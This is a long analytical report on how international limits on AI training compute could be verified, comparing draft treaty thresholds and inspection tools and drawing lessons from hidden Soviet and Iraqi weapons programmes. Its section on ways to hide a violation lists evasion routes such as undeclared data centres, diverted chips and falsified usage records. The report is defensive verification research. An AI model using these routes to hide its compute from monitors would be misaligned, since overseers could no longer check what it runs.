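# Lessons from hidden treaty violations for verifying international limits on AI compute

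## What inspectors would have to check under a limit on AI compute

A limit on AI compute is a proposed international agreement under which states would cap the computing power ("compute") used to train or run artificial intelligence systems. Most of this power comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Supporters want to slow or halt work on AI systems that could escape human control, unsettle relations between armed states or help people make weapons. No such agreement is in force, so any judgement about how well inspectors could police one must be inferred, partly from tests of the technology and partly from the record of older treaties. Those treaties cover nuclear and biological weapons, whaling, fishing and ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments secretly broke some of them for years.

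*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process that lets the members of an agreement assess each other's compliance. It compares the lack of verification to a prisoner's dilemma. Two states may both prefer a mutual limit to a race, but each will keep racing if it cannot tell whether the other has stopped.

### Why the proposals control chips

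Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and nobody can count. A chip sits in one place, draws power and gives off heat, and Harack and colleagues judge physical hardware the easiest of the three inputs to control verifiably. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that work on the most capable systems needs thousands of them. (They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours halting the development of AI far beyond human ability, and they have written out a full draft treaty.)

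Few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines. Chip production therefore has a bottleneck that uranium mining and fishing lack, and inspectors in a handful of plants could in principle see almost every leading AI chip before it reached a buyer.

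The parties care about what an AI system can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a strict limit may become loose within a few years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some kinds of AI research, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers because there is no hardware to count. Chips at different sites can also work together, and Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

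### Where the proposals draw the line

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number it performs per second. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. A compute threshold is the amount of computation or chip capacity above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors an activity.

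Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

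| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on the size of a chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
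| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest would forbid new training runs on a scale that developers have already passed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They defend the low threshold by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and that setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Their draft would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

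A strict compute limit is much harder to police than a lax one, because a cheat can break it with a much smaller site. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. A run of C operations on N chips then takes about C / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds. On that estimate, 1,000 H100s would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Reaching 10^25 in the same time would take 10,000 chips, and even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^27.

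By the same arithmetic, a cluster of H100s at the cap of 16 chips would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap's weak point is that clusters can be combined. If the distance between them did not reduce efficiency, about sixty clusters of that size could together reach the ban in a month.

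### Three tasks for the inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten hold that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control, and they divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must stop the misuse of chips they already monitor, bring every new chip under monitoring as it leaves the factory, and find hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that the state has not declared. If no new chip escapes monitoring, inspectors need to search only for an ageing stock of chips made before the agreement began.

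Two of the tasks have a crude fallback if subtler methods fail. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, its operator can cut the power and let them confirm that it stays off. If they cannot track new chips, the parties can halt production, because only a few plants matter. Finding hidden capacity has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a site whose location is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this task to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. According to their table, two of the four proposals that set a threshold, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Aguirre, contain no measure for finding hidden capacity.

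A slightly older scheme, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), instead separates checking a state's declared uses of compute from ruling out undeclared ones. To check declared uses, inspectors confirm that AI models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that those models have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, they confirm that all the computing done in known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

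The two schemes cover the same kinds of cheating but classify one of them differently. Koopmanschap and Barten class a secret training run inside a declared data centre as misuse of monitored chips, while Baker and colleagues class it as undeclared activity, along with secret sites. The second classification is useful because a declared building can house undeclared work, so inspectors could have a complete list of buildings and still not know everything that goes on in them.

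Baker and colleagues also explain that inspectors can't leave any part of the job weak, because a state that wants to avoid exposure will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught. If there are four routes to cheating, the chance of detection that matters is the lowest of the four, not the average. They note an exception, in which a state commits small violations on several routes at once and combines the gains. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the basic way to evade nearly any rule for slowing AI companies down is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. He would start by having outside auditors check companies' regular reports on how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers.

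### Declarations, inspections and the time they take

Inspection usually begins with a declaration, in which a state lists its relevant sites, stocks and activities. Inspectors then check the declaration for correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and completeness (whether it declared everything). A visit to a declared data centre can establish whether it holds the 20,000 chips listed, but not whether another 20,000 are in an undeclared building.

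The classic tool for checking correctness is material accounting, which compares what came in with what went out and what remains, to see whether anything is missing. Baker and colleagues propose a version for computation. A data centre with a known number of chips can perform a known number of operations in a month, and the declared jobs should add up to about that total. A large gap means either idle chips or hidden work. The parallel with nuclear material is imperfect because uranium processing leaves particles that inspectors can swab from a wall years later, while forbidden work leaves no such trace on a chip.

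Checking completeness requires other methods. One is national technical means, the arms-control term for the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state uses to monitor another without its help. Harack and colleagues expect these to show the broad shape of a rival's programme, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but not what its computers calculate. Finding that out requires the rival's cooperation. Routine inspections cover declared sites on an agreed pattern, while challenge inspections take place at short notice at a site that another party suspects, declared or not. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten classify them under the control of monitored sites, while Scher and colleagues also list them as a way to locate chips, which is the use relevant to completeness.

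Inspectors also have to detect violations quickly enough. The stated aim of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear industry, is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and "timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect diversion within about a month.

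A compute agreement would also need both numbers, with the threshold as the quantity and the length of a training run as the time. If 1,000 chips can exceed the limit in a month, an annual inspection comes too late to interrupt the violation. It may also come too late to undo the result, because a trained model fits on a few hard drives and its owner can copy it before inspectors arrive. How soon the other parties discover a violation after it starts (the detection lag) therefore matters as much as whether they discover it at all.

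### Checking an industry and checking a rival's arsenal

Two traditions of inspection could serve as models. In the IAEA's, international staff check a lawful industry while its power reactors keep running and its fuel plants keep shipping. The inspectors confirm that nothing is diverted from permitted uses to forbidden ones. When the agency finds an apparent breach, it refers the matter to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and leaves any punishment to them, as Baker and colleagues note.

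In the other tradition, rival powers check each other's weapons. The weapons are secret, the inspectors work for the opposing government, and each side relies heavily on its own satellites and spies. The Soviet Union and the United States did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Harack and colleagues cite that treaty as a deal that new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible.

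A compute limit would share features with both civilian nuclear safeguards and arms control between military rivals. Most data centres are commercial and would carry on with permitted work, as reactors do under safeguards. But the most important parties, the United States and China, are military rivals, and their armed forces and intelligence services want the same chips as their companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both countries as nuclear-weapon states, so neither has had to open its whole nuclear industry to IAEA inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose a combination of the two models. A technical body would coordinate inspections, a council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and each of the two countries would keep its own independent means of checking compliance.

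An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a data centre complies with the rules may also see the models, training data and code that its owner most wants to protect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine. This is why so many of the proposed tools are devices that would let a foreign inspector check a narrow point without seeing anything else.

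### The proposed mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it would do | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Production tracking | Follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre | New chips |
| Chip registry | Record who owns each chip and where it is | New chips |
| Location check | Test where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places | New chips |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Watch the chips on site | Monitored chips |
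| On-chip security features | Make the chip keep a trustworthy log of its own work | Monitored chips |
| Network tap | Record or fingerprint the traffic on a data centre's cables for later checking | Monitored chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measure how hard the chips worked, for comparison with the declared jobs | Monitored chips |
| Re-running declared work | Repeat samples of a declared job on trusted chips and compare the results | Monitored chips |
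| Offline licensing | Let a chip run only while it holds a valid licence | Monitored chips |
| Satellite and aerial images | Look for the cooling equipment of undeclared data centres | Hidden capacity |
| Electricity records | Look for large, steady loads that no declared site explains | Hidden capacity |
| Challenge inspection | Send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice | Hidden capacity and monitored chips |
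| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Draw on what employees know | All three |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepts and cyber operations | All three |

These tools are at very different stages of development. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but most of the electronic tools do. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the devices on and around chips until research on them has advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. A treaty signed now would have to rely on cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that pausing AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites,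 and that the newer tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

### The state of talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced nothing that would limit compute. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They had held a first session by 24 September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they announced a standing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Two months later, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes,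 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of effort,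 so the pledge would also be among the hardest promises to check.

The United States, meanwhile, restricts chips unilaterally. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Bessent added that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy under licence because it is building its own supply. He thought that supply was probably many years behind. These export controls bind only one side, and they give China a reason to build chip factories that don't depend on the present bottleneck. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs the main unfinished business.

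Supporters of a compute agreement disagree about what stands in its way. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. Salib (2026) thinks China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Meanwhile, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for further testing with public authorities and industry in both countries.

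### Five ways to hide a violation

A state that signed a compute limit could hide a deliberate breach in five main ways, all with counterparts in the history of earlier agreements.

Inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centres, the most obvious kind of violation. These might be underground or inside a factory whose power use already looks high. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train leading models in submerged data centres and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. It remains unclear whether anyone could build submerged data centres large enough for this.

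A secret site would need chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for leading AI chips isn't feasible for now because such plants are too large and complex. The chips would therefore have to be diverted from known factories or hidden before the agreement starts. Diverted chips leave the factory with papers for a declared data centre but end up elsewhere through smuggling, a front company or theft in transit. Production tracking directly addresses this. But chips bought during the years of negotiation never pass through the tracking system, and a state that leaves them out of its opening declaration breaks the agreement on its first day without moving anything. Inspectors can find these chips only by checking whether the declaration is complete.

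The remaining methods do not require a secret building. One is to let inspectors into the sites they need to see but give them false records. A state might list working chips as scrapped, log a long training run as several short ones, or alter meter readings before anyone compares them. Inspectors can guard against this by checking the state's figures against a second set that it does not control, such as the chipmaker's sales ledger or readings from a sealed sensor.

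A permitted site could do forbidden work even if its chip count and electricity bill were accurate. The chips that answer customers' questions can also train a new model, so a data centre with a genuine business could run a prohibited job among thousands of lawful ones. Inspectors who knew the address, the owner and the number of chips would still have to establish what the chips were doing. Biology poses the same problem, since a laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment and expertise that a weapons programme needs.

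## Biological weapons work hidden inside permitted laboratories

The Soviet Union and Iraq both used the overlap between civilian biology and weapons work to hide weapons programmes for years. The Soviet Union did so under a treaty that had no inspections, but Iraq hid its programme while United Nations inspectors were visiting its laboratories.

### The Soviet programme and its civilian cover

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep the kinds and amounts of germs and toxins that they can justify for peaceful or protective work, such as making vaccines. Whether growing a flask of anthrax breaks the treaty therefore depends on its purpose. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators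 removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement to the US Congress by the co-author of a long history of the programme.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its existing programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. It wanted to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work went to a new organisation called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company with some forty research and production facilities, whose staff were split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures. The real medical work made its civilian cover hard to disprove.

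*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces Biopreparat's cover to the Soviet Union's large civilian industry, which already grew microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and animal feed. This industry gave Biopreparat what intelligence officers call a "legend", a legitimate reason to exist, although Biopreparat reported to a directorate of the military General Staff.

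Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the programme, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, along with a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were mobilisation plants, which together could have begun producing thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. An inspector who visited such a plant in peacetime might have found no weapons agent in it.

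Few people knew the whole of the programme. Zilinskas reports that it was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal, and that officials needed a special clearance to learn about it. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, which told them that the United States was doing the same work, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew that the programme existed and was illegal. He adds that Gorbachev repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders.

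### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to describe how American intelligence analysts then went back over satellite images and intercepts from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The analysts concluded that anthrax spores had escaped into the air, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

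The meat story was hard to dismiss. Anthrax was common among the region's livestock, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence. The agency's analysts thought some victims had fallen ill from contaminated meat, but Meselson noticed that the intelligence reports, which came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors, contained no sign of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had seen nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak might have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which turned out to be unsubstantiated.

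Soviet doctors presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating infected meat. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

Meselson changed his mind after going to Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes visits in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team instead used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, along with autopsy notes, grave markers and interviews with relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added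 one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

The investigators could establish both a home and a workplace for 66 of these 77 patients, and they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived inside the strip. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

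The team concluded from patients' movements and wind records that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April. Five patients were army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes at a base next to the compound. The classes began on 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. During the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings.

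People kept falling ill for six weeks, which a single release could explain. In experiments on monkeys, anthrax spores survived in the lungs for many weeks, and some animals fell ill as late as 90 days after exposure. Six weeks had seemed too long for a single release because earlier estimates put the incubation period of inhaled anthrax at two to six days, but those estimates rested on very little human data.

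The map showed where the anthrax came from but not why the army had it. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they did not know what work was done at the compound. They estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which was small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have been released, which would suggest production. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the West, supported the specialists' view, saying that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system.

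### A defector and a partial admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the West its first inside account of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989 (in late October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). After British and American officials questioned him, their governments jointly asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the programme.

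In January 1991 the Soviet government let a British and American team tour four Biopreparat sites. The hosts spent hours on speeches and meals, kept some laboratories shut and said the rest were for vaccine research or defence. The visitors left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, but they had nothing that could force the Soviet government to admit it. By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

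The admission followed a change of government. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct, and he said so publicly that May. In September, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to the defence ministry's biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled over the details until the talks collapsed in 1996.

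Foreign inspectors entered the plants of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again says that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from former Biopreparat employees, and defectors exposed its civilian half far better than its military half. Zilinskas writes that none of the officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny its existence or its purpose.

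### Iraq and the missing growth medium

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history by the UN body that inspected the country in 2002 and 2003. Its government broke a stricter rule, UN Security Council Resolution 687, which was passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War. The resolution required Iraq to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear weapons work. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had its own aircraft, could check undeclared sites without notice. Iraq remained under sanctions and an oil embargo during the inspections.

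Iraq at first declared no biological facilities. In August 1991 it admitted to some military research at Salman Pak, which it later described as the work of ten people. Its main weapons plant was at Al Hakam, which inspectors visited in 1991. *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (UN, 2003) found that by then Iraqi staff had removed every obvious trace of the plant's past and were using its equipment to make yeast for animal feed. The inspectors could see that Al Hakam and several other sites were capable of weapons work, but they found no conclusive evidence that any of them had done it.

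Some things about Al Hakam made no sense for a feed factory. The animal house had costly filters on both its incoming and outgoing air, like those a laboratory needs for infectious agents. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy and had given false information about where one of its fermenters would go. When the inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraqi officials said they had lost that page. Each of these was suspicious, but Iraq had an answer for most of them, such as that the filters kept diseases from spreading among the animals.

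The stronger evidence came from Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. In late 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected, including information from Iraq's foreign suppliers, and attempted a material accounting of these purchases. The first three rows below give the commission's figures, published in April 1995 in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The last two follow from Iraq's statement that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year.

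| Growth medium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 by the state's technical purchasing agency | about 39 |
| Found by inspectors, still in storage | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used from 1988 to 1994 | 1.4 |
| Still missing if all hospital use came from this import | at least 15.6 |

At 200 kg a year, the import would have lasted the hospitals 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used about one tonne.

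Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said that the missing 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. The commission checked this story against other facts. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of up to 1 kg, because it spoils soon after opening, but this medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order left out the types that hospitals use most. By Iraq's account, the medium had gone only to regions that later had riots, which excluded Baghdad. Nobody had tried to restock the looted hospitals, although tonnes of the same medium sat in storage. Meanwhile, the health ministry had kept buying its usual small packs. Iraq produced delivery documents and then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

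The commission concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the material for weapons and used part of it, though none of this proved that anyone had made a weapon. But the gap gave Iraq something specific to explain, which the visits to Al Hakam had not. The calculation also relied on sellers' records that Iraq could not alter.

UNSCOM had confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, after interviewing more than 50 Iraqi personnel, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. Iraq denied everything until 1 July, when it admitted producing two biological agents in quantity at Al Hakam but still denied putting them into weapons. The accounting was probably not the only reason Iraq admitted this. A month earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had offered to address the biological question if the inspectors closed their chemical and missile files,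 which Iraq hoped would end sanctions.

On 4 August Iraq submitted what it called a full and final declaration, again denying that it had any biological weapons. The inspectors had already seen a draft and strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures for production and growth medium to account for the missing tonnes. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration. It now said that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them during the Gulf War. The commission reported this in October in another United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding this from them.

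UNSCOM's chairman met Kamel only after Iraq had made this admission. The defection had its largest effect before inspectors had spoken to him, presumably because the Iraqi government expected him to tell them everything. On 20 August the commission also obtained a large cache of documents. According to the United Nations (1996), the information Iraq released after Kamel left confirmed many of the commission's earlier observations and revealed previously unknown documents.

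Iraq's figures did not add up even after it confessed. It said that it had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present and without complete records. In July 1998 a panel of international experts concluded that this account could not be verified. American officials later treated such gaps as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons, and in January 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell demanded proof that it had destroyed them. After the invasion that March, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no stockpile. One former weapons worker told the group that Iraq had used about 550 kg of the growth medium it had declared lost to make anthrax that it never declared. Although the missing medium was good evidence of past production, it was a poor guide to what Iraq still had in 2003.

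### Proving what a laboratory is for

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five security agreements for lessons about AI. They conclude that the biological convention missed the Soviet programme because it lacked verification and relied too much on what states said about themselves. Iraq complicates that conclusion, because inspectors there had far greater powers than the convention's members have ever agreed to and still needed four years to get an admission about a plant they had visited in the first year.

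Visits can also fail to clear an innocent state. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. Its leader complained that the visit was superficial, and Zilinskas found that Soviet officials went on believing, or at least telling their scientists, that the weapons work had moved elsewhere. The same laboratory equipment can fit several explanations, so seeing it doesn't show visitors whether the host's explanation is true.

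In both countries, insiders and records from outside the site did more than visits to establish its purpose. The visits to Iraq were still useful, because inspectors had to find and weigh the 22 tonnes in storage before anyone could calculate that 17 were missing. Visits also let them question staff and compare documents. By October 1995 the commission was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, because almost any place with a fermenter could contribute to a weapons programme.

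Supply records help only when a state buys from sellers who will disclose their sales. In the 1990s Iraq began trying to make its own growth medium, which would have avoided the kind of foreign supply records that had exposed it, although the Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that it used this medium for anthrax. Inspectors can't depend on insiders either. Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention took effect, if Leitenberg's date is right, and nobody could have counted on his defection or Kamel's.

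Two cases can't show how often such methods work. Historians know about these programmes because people exposed them, and any that stayed hidden are missing from the comparison. Iraq was also a defeated country under an oil embargo, with a strong reason to satisfy its inspectors. The Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower, and Russia kept the military laboratories closed to outsiders after it collapsed.

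## Undeclared nuclear plants in inspected states

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over the teams that visited Al Hakam, because highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few peaceful uses and making them leaves lasting traces. Yet Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria all hid nuclear work from the IAEA after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq did part of it at a site that inspectors visited twice a year.

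### What inspectors checked before 1991

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state lists its material and describes each plant that handles it. Inspectors then account for the material at agreed points in those plants, aided by seals and cameras.

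The agreement also made the agency responsible for confirming that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, but it had almost no means of doing so. It had no satellites or spies, and no routine right to enter a building the state had not listed. It could request a "special inspection" of an unlisted site, but before the 1990s it never used that power to search for an undeclared plant. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states had wanted narrow access, to protect trade secrets and keep costs down. Negotiators also expected a cheating state to divert material from a civilian plant, because building a complete second set of plants in secret looked too expensive. The agency allocated inspections by how much material each state declared, so much of its effort went to countries with large, open nuclear industries.

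*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that this system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although the weapons programmes behind them all became known or ended before producing a bomb.

### Iraq's secret enrichment

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Iraq secretly worked on producing both. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment for weapons raises that share to around 90%. Plutonium forms in uranium inside a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically.

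Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), inspectors who visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers speculated about what else Iraq was doing, but the IAEA had no firm information.

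In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes by weight. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then dropped them for cheaper methods, so few people expected anyone to try them again. Iraq was installing them on a larger scale at Tarmiya, which it described as a transformer factory. Iraqi officials later confirmed to the IAEA that almost all of the country's work on chemical enrichment had also taken place at Tuwaitha.

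Iraq even misused equipment that was under safeguards. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports, Iraq irradiated nuclear material in one of the inspected reactors and recovered about five grams of plutonium from it in a Tuwaitha laboratory. That is less than a thousandth of the amount needed for a bomb. But inspectors' regular visits had not revealed the misuse, and Australia's delegate told the IAEA's member states in 1991 that it was especially concerning that a safeguarded facility was involved.

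Inspectors learned all this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept Security Council Resolution 687. When the first team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991, bombs had wrecked every important building and Iraqi staff had removed the equipment. In one area, someone seemed to have done more damage after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit a transformer factory. Proposals to look for hidden data centres through electricity records rely on the same kind of mismatch, but the inspectors at Tarmiya noticed it only once they were inside.

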